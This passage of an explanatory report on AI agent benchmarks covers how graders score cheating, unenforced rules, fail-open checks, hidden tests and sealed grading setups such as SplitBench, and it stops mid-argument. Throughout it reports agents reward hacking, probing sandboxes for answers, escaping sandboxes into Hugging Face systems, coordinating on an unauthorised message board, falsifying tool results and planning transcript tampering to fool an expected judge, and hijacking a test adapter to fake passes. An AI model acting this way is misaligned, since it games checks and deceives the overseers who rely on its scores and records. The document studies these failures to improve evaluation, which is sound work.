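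Opus 4.8 apparently took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved properly. Its eleven passes with cheating were poor evidence of skill on their own, but its baseline score was close to its score under the rules. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so some of these changes are due to chance. The tasks also come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and if a model reproduced a published solution from its training, the transcript would show no sign of cheating.

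The baseline result also exaggerates misconduct for some purposes. The agents had a web search tool and no instruction against using it to look up solutions, and many of the baseline cases may be such searches. The 11 cheated passes under the severe instructions, which came from eight models, are much stronger evidence that models will break a rule. Under these instructions, the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the agent's own sandbox for answers.

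### Three time horizons for one model

How evaluators treat cheating can change a headline result by more than a factor of 20. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

METR's definition of cheating, which combines elements of CAISI's and AISI's, covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

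Suppose a model makes n attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeds honestly in h of them and cheats in c. An evaluator can calculate its success rate in three ways:

- Count cheating as failure: h / n
- Discard the attempts with cheating: h / (n − c)
- Count cheating as success: (h + c) / n

If a model makes ten attempts, with three honest successes and three passes by cheating, its success rate is 30% when the cheating attempts count as failures, 43% when they are excluded, and 60% when they count as successes. For eight-hour tasks, the model's time horizon would be below eight hours by the first two methods and above it by the third.

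For GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were much further apart:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Success | Over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model did the tasks as intended. It can underestimate the model's ability, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved, as Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have done on Cybench. Counting cheating as success measures only how often the model can pass the grader.

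Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat most when a task is hard. Here it also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

Under METR's standard method, a narrower definition of cheating would also have raised the estimate above 11.3 hours, because passing attempts that no longer counted as cheating would have changed from failures to successes.

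The choice also affects comparisons with other models. Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and The Decoder pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was either somewhat behind it or far ahead, depending on the choice. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so any estimate in that range is unstable even without cheating.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

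## Written rules and what the grading code enforces

A rule that cheating counts as failure affects a benchmark's scores only if a program, a model or a person applies it to the attempts. If none of them does, people who read the benchmark's paper may still take a pass as evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

### Five places where a rule can appear

- **The paper** tells readers what the designers count as success.
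- **The task prompt** tells the agent what it must and mustn't do.
- **The sandbox settings** block certain actions, for example by cutting off the internet.
- **The grading code** decides whether an attempt passes.
- **The version actually run** is the copy of the prompt, settings and code that produced a particular score. It can lack a check that the paper describes.

An output-only grader enforces only the rules in its code. If a rule appears only in the paper or the prompt, an agent that breaks it gets the same score as one that follows it and produces the same output. A process grader has the same limit if nobody included the rule in its code or criteria.

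A rule in the prompt can still change the average score, because agents often obey it. In the Cybench study by Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating, but the flag check accepted flags from agents that cheated anyway.

CAISI added a rule to CVE-Bench's instructions requiring agents to use the specified vulnerability, but an agent that ignores the rule will still pass if the grader checks only whether the server is down. The rule is still worth stating, because agents that follow instructions will attempt the intended task, and reviewers can learn more about an agent from a transcript that shows it breaking an explicit rule. The wording needs care, because a rule that is too broad, like CVE-Bench's old limit on outside files, puts agents that follow it closely at a disadvantage.

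### Comparing the rules one at a time

An evaluator can find unenforced rules by listing every rule in the paper and the prompt, then looking for whatever enforces each one in the version that ran. The evaluator also notes what evidence the system keeps for each rule and what happens to the score if that evidence is missing.

Suppose the designers of the invented airline benchmark have blocked internet access and added a model judge, which reads the agent's messages and fails any attempt that promises a refund the policy forbids. They haven't noticed that agents can read the folder of expected databases. Five of their rules would look like this:

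| Rule | Where stated | What enforces it | Evidence kept | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bookings in the expected state | Paper | The grading code compares the databases | Final database | The attempt fails |
| Look up the date of purchase before deciding | Prompt | Nothing | Log of tool calls | The score doesn't change |
| Don't open the folder of expected databases | Prompt | Nothing | None | The score doesn't change |
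| Don't use the internet | Paper and prompt | The sandbox blocks it | Log of blocked connections | The score doesn't change, and the block still works |
| Don't promise a refund the policy forbids | Paper and prompt | The model judge | Transcript | The code skips the judge, so the attempt passes if the databases match |

Nothing enforces the look-up rule or the folder rule, but they need different repairs. The log already shows whether the agent looked up the date, so the designers only have to write code that checks the log, and they can run that code on old attempts too. The records don't show whether an agent opened the folder, so the designers have to move the folder or start recording which files agents open. Neither change will help with scores they have already published.

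Enforcing the internet rule doesn't require evidence of a breach, because the block prevents breaches. The log of blocked connections still helps someone check that the block was switched on.

Reading the code is not always enough to fill in the table, since a check may exist but never run. Testing each rule with an attempt that breaks only that rule is more reliable. If the attempt passes, nothing is enforcing the rule. The evaluator can then delete the evidence of the violation and grade the attempt again to see whether the grade changes.

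If the airline benchmark's paper lists all five rules and reports that an agent passed 80% of its attempts, readers will probably assume that the agent followed all five rules in the attempts it passed. The score supports this only for the state of the bookings and, if the block and the judge were working, for the internet and refund rules.

### Failing open and failing closed

When evidence is missing, a check that fails open passes the attempt, and one that fails closed rejects it. The terms come from engineering. An electric lock on a fire exit should open in a power cut so that people can get out, while the lock on a bank vault should stay shut.

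Suppose an agent does the task in 60% of its attempts and the grader is accurate whenever it has evidence, but a fault in the evaluator's software loses the evidence for a random 10% of attempts. The grader will pass 0.9 × 60% = 54% of all attempts on the evidence. The reported score is 54% if the grader fails closed, rejecting attempts without evidence, and 64% if it fails open, passing them.

More generally, let g be the share of all attempts that the grader checked and passed, and m the share it could not check because evidence was missing. If the grader makes no mistakes on the attempts it checks, the true success rate lies between g and g + m. A grader that fails closed reports g, and one that fails open reports g + m. An evaluator could also drop the unchecked attempts and report g / (1 − m), which gives the correct 60% in this example. That estimate is correct only if the unchecked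 attempts succeed as often as the checked ones.

Failing open is especially risky when the agent can affect the evidence. If the airline's code skips the judge whenever the transcript is missing, an agent that deletes its transcript can promise any refund and still pass. Failing closed removes this advantage, but honest agents then lose points for faults they didn't cause.

Failing closed is not always the cautious choice either. A company choosing an agent to handle cancellations will usually prefer a score that is too low to one that is too high. A laboratory testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks has the opposite concern, because a score that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. Either evaluator can avoid this choice by recording a third verdict, "ungraded", and publishing how many attempts received it.

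### ExploitGym's two conditions for success

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real security flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives the software, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to build an attack that runs code it has no permission to run.

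*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for success. The agent must submit a secret flag that it should be able to reach only through an attack, and a judge agent must conclude that the attack used the flaw specified in the task. The judge receives the full transcript and every file the agent produced.

The second condition exists because real software often has several flaws, and some are easier to attack than the one in the task. Wang and colleagues want to compare agents on the same flaw, and to help defenders assess how serious a particular flaw is. The two conditions give very different counts:

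| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

In total, 206 of the 575 captured flags (36%) didn't count as successes. The judges' verdicts matched those of human experts on nearly all of the 58 attempts used to test the judges.

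A grader that checked only the flag would change the comparison between models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are 16 tasks apart on flags but 37 apart on successes. Claude Opus 4.7 comes last on flags but is ahead of GLM-5.1 on successes.

Wang and colleagues found that agents most often took another route because they came across a more powerful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, an agent decided that the assigned flaw couldn't lead to an attack and searched the software for a new one. These agents showed considerable skill, which the paper treats as an important sign of capability in its own right. The paper publishes both counts, so readers can choose the one that fits their question. The count of flags is better evidence of how dangerous an agent could be to the software as a whole, while the count of successes is better evidence of whether it can exploit an assigned flaw.

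### Whether the judge ran in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. Much like the benchmark's makers, OpenAI describes the goal as measuring whether a model can exploit the vulnerability itself, not whether it can get the answer some other way.

The evaluation is well documented because agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI then gave two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, access to more than a thousand transcripts and to the staff investigating the incident.

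METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the judge did not run. METR describes this as its understanding in one place, but states without qualification in a footnote that OpenAI's configuration had no model checking for use of the set flaw. OpenAI could have disputed this, since it saw the report before publication and gave feedback that led to corrections. OpenAI's own report mentions logs that its "graders or monitors ultimately see", but this is a general remark, not a description of ExploitGym's judge.

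The number of unsolved tasks also fits METR's account. According to METR, the benchmark's makers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the assigned flaw. If a correct answer had to use that flaw, at least that share of tasks would remain unsolved. But in OpenAI's internal evaluations, only 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were never solved by any model. Either the makers' estimate is too high, or OpenAI counted some answers as correct that did not use the assigned flaw.

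It is less clear why the judge was missing. A commenter on an online forum guessed that OpenAI had used a copy of the public code from before 18 June, when the judge was added. If so, the paper described the judge in May, before the public code included it, and someone who downloaded the benchmark in early June would have run it without that check.

The rule about the set flaw was also in OpenAI's prompt. METR reports that the instructions told agents to use only that flaw and claimed that any other approach would fail. The paper and the prompt therefore both stated the rule, but nothing in OpenAI's version enforced it. Other rules had something behind them that didn't hold:

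| Rule | In the paper's evaluation | In OpenAI's July evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Get the flag by attacking the target | The target keeps the flag where only an attack should reach it | Agents found a way to work out flags without an attack |
| Use the set flaw | A judge reads the transcript | The prompt states the rule, but no judge ran |
| Don't look up solutions online | A proxy allows only software installation | Network controls were in place, but some agents got around them |

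The first row is a bigger problem than the second, because an agent that works out the flag may not have attacked anything, while one that attacks a different flaw has at least broken into the target. The flag check alone can't distinguish either case from an intended success. A judge that examined how the agent got the flag could have, so leaving out the judge removed the protection against both.

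Evaluators who know only a benchmark's name can easily compare scores that mean different things. GPT-5.5's 120 successes are 13.4% of ExploitGym, and its 210 flags are 23.4%. If a company tested a new model without the judge and reported a score of 20%, the model would appear to be well ahead of GPT-5.5's published 13.4%, but it would be behind on flags, the only measure available for both.

### Agents that expected a judge

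The missing judge still affected the agents' behavior. Some had read the ExploitGym paper during the evaluation. According to METR, they believed that a model would read their transcripts, find where the flag first appeared and decide whether they had obtained it through the assigned flaw. They called such a scorer "causal". Agents that had seen a flag obtained another way described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to reject them even if they later found a proper solution.

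The agents were wrong. METR says they could have achieved a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had worked out, but many looked for ways to make their attempts appear legitimate. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified in small tests.

These percentages come from about 1,300 transcripts, selected largely because the agents had communicated with one another through an unauthorised message board. The percentages don't apply to all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. METR thinks the 20% is probably too low, and its earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

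An unenforced rule in a paper or prompt normally has an effect only when agents obey it. Here, the rule also affected many agents that didn't obey it, because they thought a check existed and prepared to deceive it. Some may have scored lower because they held back flags that the real grader would have accepted. We can't determine from METR's report how many false passes the evaluation produced, because METR didn't carefully investigate what agents finally submitted and a large share of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July.

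Running the judge would have closed one gap, but the judge would also have needed trustworthy evidence. Agents could edit some of the logs in their own containers. METR guesses that OpenAI would have given a judge the real transcript instead of those copies, but the falsified tool results were in the real transcripts. The evidence column in the rule-by-rule table should therefore list who can change the evidence as well as where it is.

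Tasks that can't be done within the rules also made breaches more likely. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had solved. A designer who knows that a task can't be solved through the assigned flaw can use it to test whether the rule is being enforced, because any pass must be false. If the designer doesn't know, the task gives agents a strong reason to look for another route, since they can't score within the rules.

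### Attempts that never reached the grader

A grader can also reject correct work without anyone noticing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) ran models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which was designed for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes something in the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower across the nine models that used both. Using a general-purpose scaffold appeared to lower scores substantially.

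Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader. τ-bench compares the databases only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist scaffold often sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the comparison never ran and HAL stored the attempt as a failure.

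About 98% of the Tool-Calling scaffold's attempts reached the grader, but only 51% of the Generalist scaffold's did. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the environment and applied the benchmark's scoring rule, without rerunning any agent. Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, leaving the two scaffolds tied.

Generalist originally scored 0.30 with 49% of its attempts ungraded, so by the limits from the previous example, its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79. Dropping the ungraded attempts would have given 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59, which is also wrong because the ungraded attempts were not a random sample. They passed about 27% of the time, compared with 59% for the graded ones.

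Some models were affected more than the average. DeepSeek R1 scored 10% on the airline tasks, far below the 38% of an agent that does nothing, partly because grades were missing. On the 41 tasks, its accuracy with Generalist rises from 10% to 24%, and o4-mini's rises from 18% to 38%. Each model had only one or two runs, so small differences between models are uncertain. Generalist still trails Tool-Calling on seven of the nine models, down from eight.

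τ-bench's other faults still affect the corrected scores. Most of the improvement came from tasks where the correct solution only looks up information, and an agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's accuracy rose by less, from 0.28 to 0.33. This smaller increase is stronger evidence that successes were lost, because the agent had made the required change in all 23 of the ungraded attempts that passed these tasks.

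Liu reported the problem to HAL's maintainers in September 2026. They reproduced it within five weeks and marked the Generalist results as a lower limit that readers shouldn't compare directly with the Tool-Calling results. The published scores stayed the same.

### Faulty records and changing versions

The records from the same airline runs contained another error, which matters to anyone using them to check whether an agent followed a rule. τ-bench's grader works out the expected database by carrying out the correct actions in the environment the agent used. The environment adds these actions to the same list as the agent's, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's record. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence.

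An evaluator who used these records to check whether agents looked up the date of purchase could therefore credit an agent with a look-up that the grader made. Deleting the last few actions doesn't always solve this, because some of the grader's actions are in the middle of the record. Liu recommends labelling every action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.

The version of the grading code can matter as much as the model. τ²-bench lets evaluators apply new grading code to saved attempts, which is meant to keep old and new scores comparable. Liu tested this on three groups of tasks:

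| Tasks | What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The makers corrected the grading code and announced it | One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | The makers changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks | 77 of 800 attempts changed verdict, some in each direction |
| Telecom | The code misread the format of four files | The four scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points |

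The banking correction was good, but it changed the ranking, so anyone comparing scores from before and after it would have been comparing graders as well as models. In the telecom case, the program rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools, so it couldn't repeat the user's actions. It printed warnings about the individual actions but still reported a score. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17, and someone who saw only the second number would have concluded that the agent performed very poorly.

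Liu's audit also found that HAL had counted the cost of some model calls twice, so one run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. HAL's maintainers confirmed this too. None of these errors produced an impossible number, so nobody could find them by looking at the leaderboard.

Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the findings don't show how common such errors are. Similar errors are likely elsewhere, though, because every scaffold has its own way of ending a conversation and most benchmarks revise their graders. Liu's first audit also missed 73 Generalist attempts that the grader had scored, and a later version corrected the mistake.

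The proposed remedies take little work. A leaderboard can print the share of attempts that reached the grader next to each score. Reporting "0.30, with 51% graded" would have warned readers not to blame the scaffold. The leaderboard can also list the version of the grading code and task data behind each score, and publish the old and new results side by side whenever it regrades saved attempts. A program that repeats saved actions can stop without printing a score if too many of them fail. For a benchmark like ExploitGym, each score's entry would also need to show whether the judge ran.

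## Making output checks harder to satisfy by other routes

Listing which checks ran on a leaderboard helps readers interpret a score, but an agent may still be able to pass those checks easily without the ability being tested. Designers can make this harder by hiding some of the tests, requiring a value that an agent can get only by the intended route, or keeping the expected answers and the verdict out of reach of the agent's code. None of these remedies requires grading every step the agent takes. They support different inferences, so designers need to know which inference is in doubt before choosing a remedy.

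### Tests the agent can't see

If an agent can read all the tests for a program, it can write code that handles only those tests. Hidden tests run after the agent has finished, on inputs it hasn't seen. They support the inference that an agent that passed also did the task, which is one half of outcome validity.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examined how well hidden tests detect reward hacking. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For each problem, they hid a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a folder where the agents could read or edit them. A model judge also read each problem and the submitted program.

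They concluded that the hidden tests added very little to the judge. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Claude Code also submitted six programs that passed the visible tests using a heuristic, a rule that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. The hidden tests caught three of these six.

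The main reason is that the hidden tests came from the same set as the visible ones. Suppose a program gives the right output on a share r of the inputs that the test writers tend to choose. Its chance of passing m more tests, chosen independently, is

r^m.

Ten hidden tests will almost certainly catch a program that only recognises the visible inputs, because its chance of passing any one of them is close to zero. A heuristic that is right 95% of the time will pass all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the test writers never thought of some kind of input, neither the visible nor the hidden tests will include it.

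The judge can see a list of memorised answers in the code. It is still an output-only grader, because it reads the submitted program and not the transcript. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge wrongly flagged one program and, as far as Gabor and colleagues know, missed nothing. But the programs used to test the judges included only 12 cases of reward hacking. People reviewed the programs that at least one automated method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so they may have missed a hack that no method flagged. Contest programs are also short, and another study that Gabor and colleagues cite found that judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench.

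### Hidden tests that combine features

Hidden tests are more useful when they cover something the visible tests leave out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks designed this way. In a task to build a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups. The hidden tests combine all three in one query. The instructions require the features to work together, so a correct program should pass both sets.

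The benchmark reports the gap

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method used to find better versions of its program.

The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores in the paper's case studies came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent submitted a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. This table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it selected programs by visible score.

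Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", which is misleading because they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that SpecBench measures a difference in test results and doesn't directly observe tampering.

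*EvilGenie* is less favourable to hidden tests than *SpecBench*, partly because Gabor and colleagues wanted to know which agents had cheated. A failed hidden test is poor evidence of cheating, since honest programs have bugs too. Someone who only wants to know whether the program works can count the failure whatever caused it. Even then, a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the hidden tests are also a limited sample.

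Designers can also keep the instruction the same and change the starting data. In the airline benchmark, they could change a ticket's purchase date from three weeks ago to six hours ago, so that an agent repeating the old decision would fail. The grader must then work out the expected result from the new data. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grading programs written by language models could do this. One task required an agent to leave a record's status unchanged. A grading program had the original status, "Active", hard-coded, so when the record started as "Dormant", the program rejected agents that correctly left the status alone and accepted a wrongful change to "Active". Of the 172 programs that graded every main test case correctly with the original data, nine made a mistake after a relevant change to that data.

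Writing more thorough tests takes work, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that a language model could do it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write graders without seeing any solution. The graders that worked erred mainly by rejecting correct work. A benchmark that adds such tests without review could therefore replace false passes with false rejections.

### A value available only on the intended route

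Even a thorough set of hidden tests can't show whether an agent wrote a program or copied it. The output can support a claim about how the agent got its result only if it contains some evidence of the method.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built *APIFlow-Bench* around this idea. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In one of the benchmark's 467 tasks, an automatic data request has stopped working because its access token expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading from a simulated service, and report the reading with its reference number.

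A pass requires two things:

1. **The right value from the right place.** The simulated service gives the correct reading only to a request made with the renewed token at the current address. An outdated address gives different numbers. The grader checks that the correct reading is in the agent's final workspace and traces it to the response it should have come from.
2. **The right answer.** The agent fills in a form, and the grader compares each field with the expected value. It treats 48,210 and 48210 as the same number, but rejects an answer that leaves out the reference number.

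Tracing a value to a response requires a record of the responses, so this grader uses slightly more than the final output, but it doesn't prescribe an exact sequence of steps.

An agent is very unlikely to have the right value unless it made the right request, so meeting the first condition is evidence about the process. This partly answers the objection that outputs provide no such evidence.

Suppose the airline's look-up tool returned a random six-digit code with each booking, with new codes in every trial, and the agent had to include the code in its reply to the customer. An agent that guessed would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so a correct code would be strong evidence that the agent had looked up the booking.

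Requiring the agent to quote a code from the booking wouldn't show what it did with the information. An agent that believes customers can never cancel tickets under $200 would look up the booking to find the price, quote the code, refuse the request and pass. A code also can't prove that something didn't happen, for example that the agent never opened a forbidden folder. The code therefore supports the claim that the agent obtained the right information, but not that it reasoned correctly from it.

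Wan and colleagues rely on this property to publish their answer keys, since a leaked answer alone isn't enough to pass. They also publish 44,362 transcripts and acknowledge that developers could train models on the released solutions. A model trained this way might follow the intended route from memory, making all the right requests without working them out, and the grader would correctly trace the value to the right response.

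### Six faults in a careful grader

This kind of grading works only if the value really is unavailable elsewhere. Before admitting a task, Wan and colleagues ran its grader on an attempt that did nothing, on the correct solution, and on a version with corrupted evidence for each check. The grader had to pass only the correct solution. After the benchmark was complete, an independent reviewer tried to make the graders accept wrong work or reject correct work and found six faults:

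| Fault | Error it caused |
|---|---|
| The required value appeared in data the agent could copy without fetching it | False pass |
| A summary also contained a total that the agent was supposed to get by reading every page | False pass |
| The agent could guess where the final value was and skip the earlier steps | False pass |
| The agent could read a value before the step that was meant to produce it | False pass |
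| The grader expected a different success code from the one the service correctly returned | False rejection |
| The grader required a currency unit that the agent had no way to know | False rejection |

In all four false passes, an agent could get the right value by another route, which the automatic checks missed because none of them tested one. Wan and colleagues repaired all six faults before collecting their published results. But one reviewer did the audit in a single pass, so other faults may remain. The first condition is also missing from 28 of the 241 single-step tasks, which have no task-specific list of what the final state must contain.

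Requiring evidence of the route can also make a task unfair. The benchmark includes 226 longer tasks that join several steps. The 19 models tested made 1,710 attempts at 18 of these tasks, and every attempt failed. The graders for those 18 tasks check intermediate steps that the shortened instructions don't mention. A reference solution passes, so the tasks are possible, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether they are simply difficult or the instructions leave out too much.

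### Keeping the verdict away from the agent's code

Hidden tests and traceable values both depend on the grader receiving an accurate account of what happened. Some of BenchJack's exploits falsified that account where the agent and the evaluator shared an environment. Sealing the agent's original sandbox doesn't fully solve this, because the evaluator still has to run the agent's code somewhere to test it.

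*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, which runs the code in one environment and judges the results in another. SplitBench supports the most basic inference from a score, that the expected result really occurred when the evaluator tested the agent's work.

In their main example, the agent has to add a feature to ABS, a small programming language. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` should take every second letter, giving "ace". In the original benchmark, a single test file contains the expression, the expected answer and the comparison, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench separates them:

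| Component | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent environment | Gives the agent the public instructions and a place to work | The agent edits the program that runs ABS code |
| Candidate | Contains the files the agent changed, within permitted folders | The edited source code, without any test files |
| Baseline | Provides a clean copy of the original project, to which SplitBench adds the candidate | The original ABS project |
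| Evaluation environment | Runs the candidate without network access, starting afresh for each group of tests | The edited ABS program runs here |
| Challenge | Supplies the test inputs without the expected answers | `"abcdef"[::2]` |
| Adapter | Passes the inputs to the candidate and reports what comes back, without judging it | It reports "ace" if the feature works |
| Oracle | Holds the expected answers outside the evaluation environment and decides the verdict | It compares the reported value with "ace" |

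If the agent's code takes over the whole evaluation environment, including the adapter, and reports that every test passed, the report has no effect, because the Oracle compares the value it receives with "ace". The code can send a made-up value, but that value must be correct for an expression that the code receives only during the test. If the tests are good, the easiest way to produce correct values is usually to do the task.

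The Oracle also needs protection from the values it receives. SplitBench limits their size and format, as well as the Oracle's time and memory. If malformed data crashes the Oracle, the attempt fails.

### Converting two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE (a set of long software projects). One agent rewrote each task's grading, and another looked for faults until it approved the result. They converted 180 of the 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 each. Many of the other 22 require something SplitBench can't check from files and returned values, such as a service that keeps running or a program that meets a speed target.

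They then had two coding agents attempt the tasks and graded the same files with both SplitBench and the original graders. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve others, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The 98.7% excludes seven attempts that SplitBench refused to grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower agreement to 98.2%.

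High agreement shows that the conversion didn't change what the tests accept in ordinary use. The verdicts can still be wrong, because a faithful conversion keeps the original tests' mistakes.

To test the security, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. It made one attempt at each task with only a description of SplitBench, and another with the adapter and the Oracle's code as well. It never received the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The rest ended as follows:

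| Result | With a description only | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed because of an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

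The 75% comes from one model making one attempt per task, so it is not a general rate of protection. The model was told to stop if it found no way to pass, so some rejected attempts may have involved no real attack. Its instructions also ruled out escaping from the container. SplitBench rejected all 429 attacks used to check the conversions, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Houlamy and colleagues accepted a conversion only if it rejected every attack in its set.

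The separation is also incomplete in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, where SplitBench still accepts the original test program's report on whether old features work. A candidate could falsify that report but would still need to return the right values for the new feature.

### A secure grader and a valid test

Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens (units of text) in a dataset, but the test checks only whether the right number appears somewhere in its answer file. An attacker passed with a file containing every number below ten million, even though SplitBench had protected the test from tampering and applied it correctly.

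Protecting a measurement ensures that its verdict depends only on the evidence the designers intended to use. The measurement is valid only if that evidence also supports the claim people want to make. Even in a perfectly secure system, a null agent would still pass the airline benchmark's task with the three-week-old ticket. An insecure grader, however, can still give useful scores for agents that never tamper with it.

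In a Terminal-Bench task about proving a rule of addition, the test checks that the proof file compiles and contains certain text. One attacker passed by redefining the plus sign so that the statement became trivial. *AutoformBench* (2026), which uses the proof language Lean, also grades in a clean workspace, but its grader compares the statement and the fixed definitions with trusted copies and allows only approved axioms. A pass shows that the agent submitted a proof of the required statement, and the proof covers even inputs that a test writer might have overlooked. The agent may still have remembered the proof rather than worked it out.

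Most software tasks have no equivalent of a complete proof, and the three faked implementations show a limit of SplitBench. In one, the agent had to make a software library reject text containing line breaks where they create a security risk. The candidate left the library unrepaired, but its code took control of the adapter and reported a rejection whenever the test input contained a line break. The Oracle therefore received exactly the values that a repaired library would have produced. This was a false pass because the library still had the security problem when used outside the test.

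In another case, the agent had to add certain statistics to a data-analysis library, and its code sent the test inputs to a different library that already calculated them. Whether reusing another library is acceptable depends on the task. A company that only wants correct statistics may not object if the feature also works for its users. A test of whether an agent can write the calculation itself should fail the attempt, even if every number is right.

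Keeping the adapter secret would make such fakes harder to write, but Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent may know how the grader works. They leave stricter conditions to each task's author. Zhang and colleagues tell models that write graders to mark a requirement as unchecked, instead of inventing a test for it, when the available evidence can't show whether it was met.

The submitted files contain some of the missing evidence. A person or model judge who read them could find the code that takes over the adapter, much as the judge in *EvilGenie* could find stored answers. But the files show only how the program produces its values, so an agent that copied a good solution may submit the same files as one that worked it out.

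## Grading the process as well as the result

A transcript often shows whether an agent worked out its solution or copied one, because the agent must run a command to open a published solution and the transcript records commands. Evaluators can use this evidence after a test to interpret the scores, or they can make the agent's steps part of the grade.

### The argument for log analysis

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators can't do without transcripts. Their "log analysis" covers everything the agent received, did and produced, along with the grader's decision. The argument goes roughly like this:

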